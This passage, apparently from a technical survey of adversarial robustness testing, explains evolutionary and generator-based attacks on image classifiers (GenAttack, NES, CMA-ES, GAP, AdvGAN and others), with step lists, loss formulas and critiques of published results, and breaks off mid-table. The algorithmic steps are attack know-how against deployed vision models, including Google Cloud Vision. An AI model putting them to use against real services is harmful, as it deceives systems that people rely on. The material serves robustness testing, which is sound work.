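Many of the compositional images contain a distinctive feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, including regions far from any photograph, so an image deep inside a class's region gets high confidence whatever it looks like. Following the network's gradient, without evolution, also produced mostly unrecognisable pictures with 99.99% confidence.

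Some of the images also misled other networks. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet.

Nguyen and colleagues also retrained networks with the fooling images as an extra class. On MNIST, 15 rounds of retraining did not help. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network assigned 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the compositional encoding to the extra class. It had learned to detect the encoding's style, so its resistance may not extend to images made in other ways.

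### GenAttack, a genetic algorithm within ε

Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, evolved perturbations of real images under an ℓ∞ limit. The attack is targeted and needs the class probabilities. It keeps only six candidates:

1. Make six copies of the image and add random noise of up to ε to every value.
2. Query all six. The fitness is the logarithm of the target class's probability divided by the total probability of the other classes.
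3. Stop if the model assigns the fittest candidate to the target class. Otherwise, copy that candidate unchanged into the next generation.
4. For each of the other five places, draw two parents at random, favouring fitter candidates.
5. Make a child by taking each value from one parent or the other.
6. Add random noise to a random share of the child's values, clip the result to within ε of the original, and return to step 2.

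The logarithm helps early on, when the target class has almost no probability, because a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 53%.

GenAttack's published crossover rule appears to contain a mistake. It takes each value from the first parent with probability $F_1/(F_1+F_2)$, where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the parents' fitnesses. Both are negative throughout the search, because fitness is negative while the target's probability is below one half and the search stops once any candidate passes that point. With fitnesses of −2 and −4, the better parent therefore supplies only a third of the values. Testers should instead weight the parents by their selection probabilities, which in this example could give the better parent 88%.

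On ImageNet, Alzantot and colleagues made two changes to save queries. They evolved the noise on a 96×96 grid and stretched it smoothly to the full 299×299 image, which reduced the number of values to search from 268,203 to 27,648. They also cut the share of values that mutate and the size of the mutations by a tenth each time the best fitness failed to improve for 100 generations in a row. The share started at 50% and never went below 10%, and the size started at 0.4ε and never went below 0.15ε. Together, these changes cut the median number of queries from 97,493 to 11,081.

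The table compares GenAttack with ZOO, an earlier attack that estimates the gradient by changing one value at a time, using two queries for each. A complete gradient for a 299×299 image would take 536,406 queries, so ZOO estimates only part of it at each step. Each cell shows the success rate on correctly classified images, then the median number of queries for successful attacks.

| Model | ZOO | GenAttack |
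|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98%, 2,118,222 | 100%, 996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3%, 2,064,798 | 96.5%, 804 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 18%, 2,611,456 | 100%, 11,081 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 trained on perturbations from other models | 6%, 3,584,623 | 95%, 21,966 |

The ImageNet rows cover only 100 images. The ratios also exaggerate GenAttack's advantage, because ZOO uses a fixed budget to reduce the perturbation's ℓ2 length, while GenAttack stops at the first success within ε. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) declined to compare their attack directly with ZOO for these reasons.

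The attack by Ilyas and colleagues is a better comparison for GenAttack because it estimates gradients with fewer queries. Alzantot and colleagues list it at 14,737 queries, a third more than GenAttack, but Ilyas and colleagues report a median of 11,550 on the same kind of network with the same limit of 0.05. Their attack succeeded on 99.2% of the 1,000 images they tested. On these figures, the two attacks are about equally efficient.

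GenAttack's clearer advantage is that it doesn't need a gradient. Against a defence that removed three bits of each pixel value, it succeeded on 95% of ImageNet images, compared with 8% for ZOO. Against JPEG compression it succeeded on 89%, though with a change limit of 0.15, or 38 brightness steps. For a randomised defence on CIFAR-10, Alzantot and colleagues averaged the fitness over 32 queries per candidate and counted a success only if the model gave the target label three times in a row. They succeeded on 70% of images, with a median of about 188,000 queries.

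### Moving a distribution instead of mixing candidates

A genetic algorithm combines candidates. An evolution strategy usually keeps a centre and a rule for drawing candidates around it, then uses their scores to move the centre. Ilyas and colleagues use an evolution strategy called natural evolution strategies (NES) to raise the average score of images drawn around the current image $x$, rather than the score of $x$ alone.

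Let $f$ be the target class's probability, $u$ a list of random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and σ the width of the cloud. The average score is $\mathbb{E}[f(x+\sigma u)]$, and its gradient with respect to $x$ works out as $\mathbb{E}[f(x+\sigma u)\,u]/\sigma$. The formula contains no gradient of $f$, so the tester can estimate it from $n$ queries:

$$g \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x+\sigma u_i)\,u_i$$

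Take an image with just two values, a current score of 0.30 and σ = 0.1. Suppose the true gradient, which the tester can't see, is (0.3, 0.2). The tester draws $u_1 = (1, -0.5)$ and uses its opposite, $u_2 = (-1, 0.5)$, as the second sample. The model returns 0.32 and 0.28, so

$$g \approx \frac{0.32\,(1,-0.5)+0.28\,(-1,0.5)}{2\times 0.1} = (0.2,\,-0.1)$$

The first value has the right sign but the second has the wrong one, because two opposite samples measure the slope along only one line. A second pair, (0.5, 1.5) and its opposite, would return 0.345 and 0.255. Using all four samples gives about (0.21, 0.29), where both signs are right.

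Opposite pairs cancel the score that the image already had. The first sample alone would give 0.32/0.1 = 3.2 times $u_1$, but 3.0 of that comes from the existing score of 0.30 and does not reflect the slope.

Ilyas and colleagues used 50 samples per estimate and passed the result to PGD as if it were the real gradient. The samples form only 25 opposite pairs and the image has 268,203 values, so the estimate is very rough. Its correlation with the true gradient should be about 0.01, compared with about 0.002 in either direction for a random guess. The attack still works because small gains add up over many steps. The median attack used 11,550 queries, enough for 231 estimates.

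Their σ was 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step. If the target accepts only ordinary image files, rounding to whole brightness levels would cancel about 95% of such changes to an unmodified image, so the tester would need a larger σ.

Ilyas and colleagues also adapted NES to models that return less information. When a model returns only its top label and that label's score, the attack starts from an image of the target class and moves it towards the original in stages, using NES to keep the target class as the top label. This succeeded on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries. For models that return only labels, they replaced the score with a count of how often slightly noisy copies of the image kept the target label. This succeeded on 90% of 100 images, but the median rose to 2.7 million queries. They also used the first attack to make Google Cloud Vision label a photograph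 of skiers as a dog.

### What CMA-ES adds, and what it costs

NES, as Ilyas and colleagues use it, draws candidates from a round cloud of fixed width. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) changes the cloud's width and shape as it searches. In each generation, it draws candidates around a centre and moves the centre to a weighted average of the best ones. It widens the cloud if the centre's recent moves are in the same direction and narrows it if they cancel out.

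A covariance matrix $C$ records the cloud's shape, with one entry for every pair of values. *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) describes two sources for its updates, the path of the centre and the steps to the best candidates. In symbols:

$$C \leftarrow (1-c_1-c_\mu)\,C + c_1\,p\,p^{\top} + c_\mu\sum_i w_i\,y_i\,y_i^{\top}$$

Here $p$ is a running record of the centre's recent moves, $y_i$ is the step from the old centre to the $i$-th best candidate divided by the cloud's width, $w_i$ is that candidate's weight, and $c_1$ and $c_\mu$ are small constants. If good candidates tend to brighten two neighbouring pixels together, the entry for that pair grows, and later candidates tend to change both pixels in the same direction.

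The matrix is far too large for a full image. An image with 150,528 values needs 22.7 billion entries, which take up about 91 gigabytes at four bytes each. The algorithm also has to factorise the matrix to draw correlated candidates, and that work grows with the cube of the number of values. A 32×32 colour grid needs only 9.4 million entries, or 38 megabytes.

In *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021) therefore evolved a 32×32 grid and enlarged each cell to a 7×7 block. They compared CMA-ES with NES and with the (1+1) strategy, which keeps one candidate, makes one mutated copy at a time and adjusts the size of its mutations. Each attack could use up to 10,000 queries per image. The table shows success rates for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50.

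| ℓ∞ limit | (1+1) strategy | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22.1% | 35.7% | 83.5% |
| 0.03 | 48.6% | 71.0% | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 70.7% | 89.8% | 99.9% |

In targeted attacks, CMA-ES succeeded on 77.1% of images, the (1+1) strategy on 6.2% and NES on 4.2%.

The comparison is unfair to NES. Qiu and colleagues gave CMA-ES 25 candidates per generation but set the NES population to one, so each step relied on a single sample. Ilyas and colleagues reached 99.2% with 50 samples, which suggests that the 4.2% reflects Qiu's settings more than the method, though Ilyas and colleagues also used a much larger budget.

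The results at the limit of 0.05 also depend heavily on chance. The starting values come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so clipping pushes about 96% of them to one extreme or the other, and the first candidates are random coloured blocks at nearly full strength. CMA-ES needed a median of 21 queries, which is within its first generation of 25, before it had updated its sampling distribution. At 0.01, its median was 1,276 queries, so that row is a better test of the search itself.

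Qiu and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES did well because it used a population, but they call for more tests. The attack probably captured little of the cloud's full shape, since the covariance matrix describing that shape has 4.7 million distinct entries and the attack made at most 10,000 queries. Averaging the best candidates and adapting the cloud's width may have mattered more.

Diagonal CMA takes less computation than full CMA because it stores only one width per value and ignores correlations. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019) reports that both versions beat earlier attacks when they searched over a coarse grid of tiles, but that some optimisers don't work well in so many dimensions.

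Whichever method the tester uses, a coarse grid limits what the search can find. Any perturbation it finds is valid, because enlarging the grid doesn't increase the largest change. But a failed search is evidence only about blocky or smooth patterns, and a finer perturbation within the same limit might still mislead the model.

### Where populations help and where they waste queries

Using a population helps the search avoid poor local optima, but this matters only if many optima fail to cause an error. That seems less common for small changes to every pixel, where PGD reaches similar losses from different starting points.

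Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, argue that the attack problem has many local optima. They ran a simple local search many times per image, raising random pixel values until the model made an error and then reducing each change as far as possible. Different runs ended with different perturbations. This is weak evidence, because the same procedure would give different results even on a two-class linear model, where the loss has no spurious local optima, since each run picks pixels at random.

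Using a population is easier to justify when the changes are discrete and have to follow rules. Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, searched for ordered lists of three image edits, such as contrast changes and colour shifts, that would make a model fail on as many images as possible. With 211 possible edits, there are 9.4 million lists. Crossover cuts two lists at the same place and swaps the ends, so every child is also a valid list.

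On MNIST, the most damaging of 10,000 independently sampled random lists reduced accuracy to 16.0% on average across six models. A genetic algorithm with ten candidates reduced it to 12.2% after testing only 1,000 lists. Each test ran the model on 1,000 images, so the genetic algorithm used nine million fewer queries. The experiment did not compare it with a random search that improves one list at a time. In their survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) find evolutionary search most useful where perturbations must meet structural or functional rules, as with malware that must still run.

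The main drawback of a population is that it delays selection. A random search with one candidate can use the result of each query immediately, whereas a population of 500 takes 500 queries before its first selection. In tests on only 20 images, Alzantot and colleagues found that larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries overall, so they gave GenAttack a population of six.

Crossover can waste queries too. In a linear model, a child that takes each value from either parent with equal chance scores, on average, halfway between its parents. The search progresses only by selecting the children that happen to score higher, and it discards most of the others.

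### Seven population methods on the same task

Zarzecki and Arabas tested seven methods on a small CIFAR-10 network and on a ResNet-18 for ImageNet. The methods were a genetic algorithm, differential evolution (DE), three versions of DE that adjust their own settings (JADE, SADE and SHADE), and two other population methods, Grey Wolf Optimizer and INFO. Each used 500 candidates for up to 500 iterations, or at most about 250,000 queries per run, and changed every pixel independently instead of using a coarse grid.

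The table gives success rates on correctly classified images, with perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ size of 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps. In the "penalty" columns, the fitness includes a small penalty for the perturbation's squared ℓ2 length.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, penalty | ImageNet | ImageNet, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 24.7% | 61.0% | 55% | 90% |
| DE | 28.6% | 59.7% | 60% | 80% |
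| JADE | 27.3% | 50.6% | 55% | 80% |
| SADE | 28.6% | 37.7% | 55% | 80% |
| SHADE | 26.0% | 40.3% | 55% | 80% |
| Grey Wolf | 1.3% | 32.5% | 10% | 90% |
| INFO | 26.0% | 26.0% | 50% | 50% |

The percentages are based on 77 CIFAR-10 images and 20 ImageNet images, so each ImageNet image accounts for five percentage points. This makes the ranking of the methods uncertain, especially since they all ran with default settings.

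The timing of the successes is a bigger concern. Without the penalty, the average time to the first success at this limit was exactly 1.0 for all seven methods. The paper labels this as queries, but it looks like iterations. Either way, the hundreds of later iterations added no successes. Adding the penalty raised most of the success rates, even though it rewards smaller changes rather than errors. Random starting candidates may account for most of the successes without the penalty, or the search may have a fault.

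Zarzecki and Arabas did not test random sampling or Square Attack. Square Attack never failed on an ordinary ResNet-50 at half this limit with 10,000 queries per image. The two results come from different networks, but using a large population that changes every pixel separately seems an inefficient use of queries. Dong and colleagues recommend that such tests report the total budget, the unit of cost, the stopping rule and the number of independent runs.

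### Crossing perturbations along a curve

Mixing two perturbations pixel by pixel can break up the patterns that made each of them work. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, replace this kind of crossover with a search along a curve between the parents. Their attack needs full access, because it uses the model's gradient to bend the curve. For parents $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the curve is

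$$B(t)=(1-t)^2\delta_1+2(1-t)t\,\delta_c+t^2\delta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

The control point $\delta_c$ starts halfway between the parents, so the curve is initially a straight line. Five gradient steps then move $\delta_c$ to raise the loss at the points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along the curve. The attack then tests several points on the curve and keeps the best one from each half as a child.

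The table compares MoCo-EA with an evolutionary attack that is otherwise the same but uses pixel-by-pixel crossover and no gradients. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average number of forward passes through the model. The success rates are consistent with about 30 images per test.

| Model and limit | Pixel-by-pixel crossover | MoCo-EA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 93.3%, 12,329 | 100%, 628 |
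| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 6.7%, 28,052 | 100%, 513 |
| ImageNet ViT-Base, ℓ∞ | 83.3%, 16,446 | 100%, 375 |
| ImageNet ViT-Base, ℓ2 | 13.3%, 26,103 | 100%, 375 |

Counting only forward passes leaves out much of the computation. One generation of MoCo-EA takes 345 forward passes and the equivalent of 225 backward passes to compute gradients, while 40 steps of PGD take 40 of each. On ImageNet, MoCo-EA succeeded after a single generation in every ℓ∞ and ℓ2 test, so most of its advantage over the baseline probably comes from the gradient rather than from evolution.

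The curve may not matter much either. Kim and colleagues connected pairs of successful perturbations for the same ImageNet image and found that every point they tested on a straight line between them also misled the model, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits. The curve helped when one perturbation had to work on two images at once. For two images of the same class under an ℓ∞ limit, 98.9% of points on the curve misled the model on both, compared with 35.0% on the straight line. But the attack crosses perturbations for a single image.

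MoCo-EA fooled a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attack on 40.5% of 8,703 correctly classified images, compared with 40.3% for AutoAttack and 39.6% for PGD. When Kim and colleagues masked the gradient by rounding each pixel value to one of six levels, MoCo-EA succeeded on 53.8% of 7,510 images and PGD on 13.5%. Rounding makes the gradient zero, so the control point should stay halfway between the parents and the curve should remain a straight line. MoCo-EA's advantage over PGD in this test therefore seems to come from averaging, mutation and selection.

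AutoAttack's result in the same test was 0.0%, which is hard to believe because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which needs no gradient, and PGD alone found about 1,000 errors. The set-up was probably faulty. Kim and colleagues also don't report a gradient attack that replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation, which is the usual way to get around this kind of masking. The test therefore doesn't show that a tester with full access needs a population-based search.

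## Training a network to produce perturbations

Unlike the searches described so far, a generator does most of its computation during training. Once trained, the generator in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) produced a perturbation for an ImageNet photograph in 0.28 milliseconds.

### The training procedure

Their method, known as GAP, works as follows:

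1. Choose an architecture for the generator. Both of the networks that Poursaeed and colleagues tried are encoder-decoders, which shrink the input to a compact form and then enlarge it to full size. A U-Net has extra connections that carry fine detail directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. A ResNet generator has a series of residual blocks in the middle, which add corrections to their input instead of replacing it.
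2. Feed the generator the image, if each image is to get its own perturbation. For a universal perturbation, feed it one fixed pattern of random noise instead.
3. Scale the output down if it exceeds the norm limit.
4. Add the result to the image and clip every value to the valid brightness range.
5. Run the perturbed image through the target and compute a fooling loss, which is low when the target makes the desired error.
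6. Backpropagate the loss through the target into the generator. Update the generator's weights and leave the target's weights frozen.
7. Repeat with more training images. When training ends, keep the generator and discard the target.

The ResNet generator beat the U-Net in most of the experiments, but it was slower. On street scenes of 1024×512 pixels, it took 336 milliseconds per image and the U-Net took 133.

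The scaling step multiplies the output by min(1, ε/size), where ε is the limit and "size" is the output's norm. Suppose the ℓ∞ limit is 10 brightness steps and the largest value in the raw output is 25. The factor is 10/25 = 0.4, so raw values of 25, −15 and 5 become 10, −6 and 2. Added to pixel values of 250, 100 and 60, they give 260, 94 and 62, and clipping reduces 260 to 255. If the largest raw value were 8, the factor would be 1 and the output would stay the same. With an ℓ2 limit of 2,000, a raw output of length 5,000 would also be scaled by 0.4. On a 224×224 colour image, that limit allows a typical change of about 5 steps in every value.

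When all values are scaled by the same factor, a single extreme value shrinks the rest. If one raw value were 250, the factor would fall to 0.04 and a raw value of 25 would become 1. Many generators avoid this by applying the hyperbolic tangent to each value separately, which gives a number between −1 and 1, and then multiplying by ε. With ε = 10, raw values of 2.5, −1.5 and 0.5 become 9.9, −9.1 and 4.6. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) uses the hyperbolic tangent only in training. During an attack, the method uses the sign function instead, so that every value moves by exactly ε. The sign function doesn't work for training because its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

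### Choosing the fooling loss

For untargeted attacks, Poursaeed and colleagues minimise $-\ln H$, where $H=-\ln p$ is the cross-entropy and $p$ is the probability that the target assigns to the true class. The table shows the effect of the second logarithm.

| Probability of the true class | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $H$ | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| $-\ln H$ | 2.25 | 0.37 | −0.83 | −1.53 |

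If the generator simply maximised $H$, lowering the target's probability for an image's correct class from 0.10 to 0.01 would increase the objective by 2.30, although the target probably already misclassifies that image. Lowering the probability from 0.90 to 0.50 for another image would increase it by only 0.59. With the extra logarithm, the gains are 0.69 and 1.88, so training concentrates on images that the target still classifies correctly. Poursaeed and colleagues say only that this loss gave good results, but the shift in emphasis is a likely reason.

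They got similar results by aiming each image at the class to which the target gave the lowest probability. On Inception v3, a loss based on the raw outputs worked best. For a targeted attack, they minimised $\ln H$ computed for the chosen class.

The loss doesn't have to involve classes. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) trains a generator against a frozen, publicly downloadable image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of features for other models to use. The loss falls as the perturbed picture's features approach those of a picture the attacker chose.

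### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained some of the earliest generators of this kind. Each network attacks one target class, and its loss has two parts:

$$\beta\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_2+\lVert f(x')-r(f(x),t)\rVert_2$$

The first part penalises differences between the new image $x'$ and the original $x$. The second compares the target's output on $x'$ with a reranked version of its output on $x$, in which class $t$ moves to the top and the other classes keep their order. To rerank, Baluja and Fischer set the score of class $t$ to 1.5 times the highest score and rescale the scores to add up to 1.

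Suppose the target gives a picture 0.60 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.10 for ship, and the attacker has chosen ship. The ship score becomes 1.5 × 0.60 = 0.90, which brings the total to 1.80. Dividing each score by this total gives 0.33 for cat, 0.17 for dog and 0.50 for ship, and the generator is trained to make the target output these scores. A simpler loss would train it towards 0, 0 and 1, which would usually require a larger change to the picture. The reranking doesn't use true labels, so the generator can be trained on unlabelled images.

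The weight β sets the balance between similarity and success. On MNIST, lowering it from 0.010 to 0.001 raised one architecture's average success rate over the ten target digits from 69.1% to 95.9%, but the altered digits resembled the originals less. The success rate excludes images that the target classifier already assigned to the chosen class.

Baluja and Fischer also attacked Inception ResNet v2, then an accurate ImageNet classifier. They compared generators that redraw the whole image with generators that output only a perturbation. The table gives the share of 1,000 validation images that the classifier assigned to the chosen class. Both types of generator in the table use the same architecture.

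| Output | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Perturbation only | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% |

Generators that redrew the picture had more freedom, and they blurred edges across it. The perturbation-only networks mostly ignored the picture and added nearly the same pattern to every image, often along an edge or in a corner. One of them added a faint piece of a soccer ball. The perturbation-only network's failure on "volcano" came from training, since the redrawing network succeeded on the same class. The failure is especially surprising because Baluja and Fischer had used that class to choose their training settings.

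### Universal perturbations from noise

A generator that never receives the image must produce a pattern that works on most images. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, train such a generator, which they call a universal adversarial network (UAN), to turn 100 random numbers into a perturbation. They begin training with perturbations at about a tenth of the permitted size and enlarge them whenever the loss stops falling. The loss is a margin computed on the logarithms of the class probabilities, plus a penalty for the perturbation's length.

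Drawing new random numbers gives a new perturbation, with almost no loss of effectiveness. On three CIFAR-10 models, networks trained with varying noise caused error rates of 66.6%, 85.1% and 75.0%, compared with 66.1%, 85.9% and 76.0% for networks trained with one fixed noise vector.

In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) train a generator to produce as many different universal perturbations as possible. The generator turns ten random numbers into a perturbation. During training, they add two different perturbations to the same image, and a diversity term in the loss increases the distance between the target's two outputs.

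The natural comparison for all three methods is the iterative algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which builds a single universal perturbation by adding up changes computed for one image after another. GAP had higher fooling rates on two older networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19. With an ℓ2 limit of 2,000, its rates were 93.9% and 94.9%, against 90.3% and 84.5% for the iterative algorithm. With an ℓ∞ limit of 10, they were 83.7% and 80.1%, against 78.8% and 77.8%. Poursaeed and colleagues also report 82.7% against 78.9% on "Inception", but that comparison is weak evidence because the GAP figure is for Inception v3 and the iterative algorithm's is for Inception v1.

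The results on ResNet-152 are mixed:

| Generator | Limit | Generator's result | Iterative method's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | ℓ2, 2,000 | 79.5% | 88.5% |
| UAN | ℓ2, 2,000 | 91.4% | 90.1% |
| UAN | ℓ∞, 10 | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| NAG | ℓ∞, 10 | 87.2% | 84.0% |

The GAP and NAG rows give fooling rates on 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The UAN rows give error rates on 10,000 of those images, because Hayes and Danezis used the other 40,000 for training. Poursaeed and colleagues don't explain GAP's nine-point loss. They used a U-Net for the ℓ2 tests, although the ResNet generator usually did better, so the architecture may be partly responsible. UAN's result with the same limit suggests that ResNet-152 isn't especially hard for generators in general to fool.

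Hayes and Danezis's method beat the iterative one on all six models they tested under the ℓ∞ limit. Under the ℓ2 limit, the iterative method did better on unseen images for four of the six, which contradicts their claim that their method consistently beats it. They also tried and failed to reproduce NAG's results without its source code. A tester who needs only one universal perturbation therefore has no strong reason to train a generator, and should at least run the iterative method as well.

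All these generators need a fair amount of data. NAG's fooling rate on ResNet-152 was 61.5% after training on 1,000 images, 87.2% with 10,000 and 91.2% with 50,000. Hayes and Danezis's figures also show that more data helps up to a certain size, although they write that the amount makes no significant difference. A UAN trained on 50 CIFAR-10 images caused errors on 17.1% of validation images, for a model that already misclassified about 6%. Training on a fifth of the full training set raised the rate to 80.2%, and using all of it added only about five percentage points.

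### A perturbation for each image

GAP's generator can adapt the perturbation to each image when it takes that image as input. The table compares the fooling rates of these perturbations with those of GAP's universal perturbations.

| Network | Universal, ℓ∞ 10 | Per image, ℓ∞ 7 | Per image, ℓ∞ 10 | Per image, ℓ∞ 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 83.7% | 66.9% | 80.8% | 88.5% |
| VGG-19 | 80.1% | 68.4% | 84.1% | 90.7% |
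| Inception v3 | 82.7% | 85.3% | 98.3% | 99.5% |

On VGG-16, the generator did worse when it received the image as input than when it produced a universal pattern. A perfectly trained generator would not do worse, because it could ignore the image and output the universal pattern. Poursaeed and colleagues note that the perturbations converged to simple patterns, though these contained some features of the images. The VGG-16 result therefore reflects a limit of the training and is little evidence of the model's robustness to per-image perturbations.

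Giving the generator the image helps much more in targeted attacks. Across ten randomly chosen target classes on Inception v3, the average success rate was 52.0% for universal perturbations and 89.1% for per-image ones, both with an ℓ∞ limit of 10.

Baronov and colleagues apply the generator in several steps. They divide the perturbation limit by the number of steps, feed each perturbed input back into the generator, and add another small perturbation. Backpropagating through every step would take a lot of memory, so at first they do it only for the last few steps and include more as training goes on.

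### AdvGAN and the discriminator

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. A generator makes images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. NAG borrows the generator but puts the frozen target in the discriminator's place, so only one network learns. AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced, keeps the discriminator and trains the generator $G$ on a three-part loss:

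$$L = L_{\text{adv}}+\alpha L_{\text{GAN}}+\beta L_{\text{hinge}}$$

- $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the fooling loss. It falls as the target's score for the chosen class catches up with the highest other score.
- $L_{\text{GAN}}$ is high when the discriminator can distinguish perturbed images from real ones.
- $L_{\text{hinge}}$ is $\max(0, \lVert G(x)\rVert_2-c)$, which penalises only the part of the perturbation's length above a chosen bound $c$. With $c=3$, a perturbation of length 2 costs nothing and one of length 5 costs 2.

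Xiao and colleagues tested the contribution of each part on MNIST, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. The fooling loss with an ordinary penalty on the perturbation's length gave a success rate of 86.2%. Replacing that penalty with the hinge, which penalizes only length beyond a set allowance, raised the rate to 91.1%. Adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%.

Poursaeed and colleagues also tried combining a discriminator with their fooling loss and found that the results got worse, but they give no figures.

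The difference may come from how each method enforces its limit. GAP scales every output during training, so the generator learns only from allowed perturbations, and a discriminator can only rule out some of these. AdvGAN's hinge restricts the ℓ2 length, but the tests use an ℓ∞ limit, so a perturbation that satisfies the hinge can still far exceed that limit. The discriminator might have steered the generator towards perturbations that suited the ℓ∞ limit better, but Xiao and colleagues did not test a version with the limit built into training.

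The tasks differed too. AdvGAN made targeted perturbations for individual MNIST digits, while Poursaeed and colleagues mention the discriminator when discussing universal perturbations. For a test with a norm limit, it makes sense to build the limit into the generator and leave out the discriminator at first. A discriminator is more useful if the perturbed input has to look natural and no norm measures how natural it looks.

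Xiao and colleagues checked how natural their images looked by showing people 100 pairs of original and perturbed photographs. People chose the perturbed one as more realistic in 49.4% of 500 judgements, about what guessing would give. AdvGAN fooled Inception v3 on all 100 images. But the ℓ∞ limit was 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps, and most perturbations that small are hard to see. Xiao and colleagues would need to test a version without the discriminator to show that the discriminator made any difference.

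In *AdvGAN++*, Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019) replaced the generator's image input with random noise and the features from the target's last convolutional layer. The generator outputs a complete perturbed image. The success rate rose from 97.9% to 98.4% on an MNIST model, from 94.7% to 97.2% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 and from 99.3% to 99.9% on a Wide ResNet. These gains are small, and the paper gives no numerical limit on the size of the perturbations. The generator also requires the target's features for every new image, whereas AdvGAN doesn't use the target after training.

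The AdvGAN++ paper reports much larger gains over AdvGAN on models trained to resist attack, but its table seems to swap two rows of AdvGAN's results. For the ResNet-32 trained with iterative attacks, the table lists AdvGAN at 14.3% and AdvGAN++ at 32.3%. Xiao and colleagues give 29.5% for AdvGAN on that model, and 14.3% is their figure for a different defence. If the AdvGAN++ figures are in the right rows, the gain is about 3 points instead of 18.

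### Copying a target that gives no gradients

A tester who can see only the target's scores can't backpropagate through it, so AdvGAN trains a copy of the target and uses the copy's gradients. The tester sends images to the target, records the class probabilities, and trains the copy to match them, a process called distillation.

A copy that matches the target on ordinary images can differ from it on perturbed ones. Suppose the generator produces a perturbation that makes the copy give 0.90 for "dog" on a picture of a cat, while the target still gives 0.80 for "cat". The generator's loss is low, but the attack has failed. If the copy never changes, the loss will not reflect this failure, and the generator may produce the same useless perturbation for many images.

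Xiao and colleagues therefore train the copy and the generator in turns:

1. Update the generator and discriminator, using the current copy as the target.
2. Send the newly perturbed images to the real target and record its answers.
3. Train the copy on those answers as well as on the answers for ordinary images. Then return to step 1.

In the example, the copy would learn that the perturbed cat is still a cat, and the generator would have to produce a different perturbation. The table shows the success rates in targeted attacks.

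| Target | Fixed copy | Copy updated during training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The fixed copy worked best on model C, probably because the two had the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 it was nearly useless, with a success rate of 10.3%. The attack could even have done nothing, because about 10% of the test images already belong to any given target class, and Xiao and colleagues don't say whether they excluded those images. Updating the copy recovered most of the 94.7% success rate that AdvGAN had with full access to the ResNet-32.

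The paper describes this attack as independent of transfer. The attack still makes perturbations on a copy of the target model and uses them on the target, but the copy keeps adapting to the target in the places that matter. The paper also doesn't report how many queries the training took, so we can't compare that number with the queries needed by a search such as Square Attack.

Baronov and colleagues train a generator to imitate an existing attack, not the target model. They run an iterative version of FGSM once on every training input, save the perturbations, and train the generator to reproduce them. This suits a tester who can get the target's gradients for only a limited time, because the method doesn't need them once the perturbations are saved.

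An attacker can also train a generator from the target's outputs, without any copy of the target. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* suggested this in 2017, using REINFORCE, a method that tries random variations and makes the successful ones more likely. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026) trains a generator this way on recordings of brain signals. An encoder converts each recording into a probability distribution over lists of 32 numbers, and a decoder turns a list drawn at random from that distribution into a perturbation. The same recording therefore gets a different perturbation each time, which gives REINFORCE variations to compare.

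### How training fails

A generator can collapse, producing almost the same pattern whatever its input. The fooling loss does not prevent this if one pattern fools the target network on most images. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) calls such a generator "degenerate" and adds a diversity term like NAG's.

Increasing diversity involves a trade-off. Mopuri and colleagues trained three generators against a ResNet-50, each with a different weight on the diversity term, and counted how many classes made up 95% of the ResNet's predictions on perturbed images.

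| Weight on diversity | Fooling rate | Classes |
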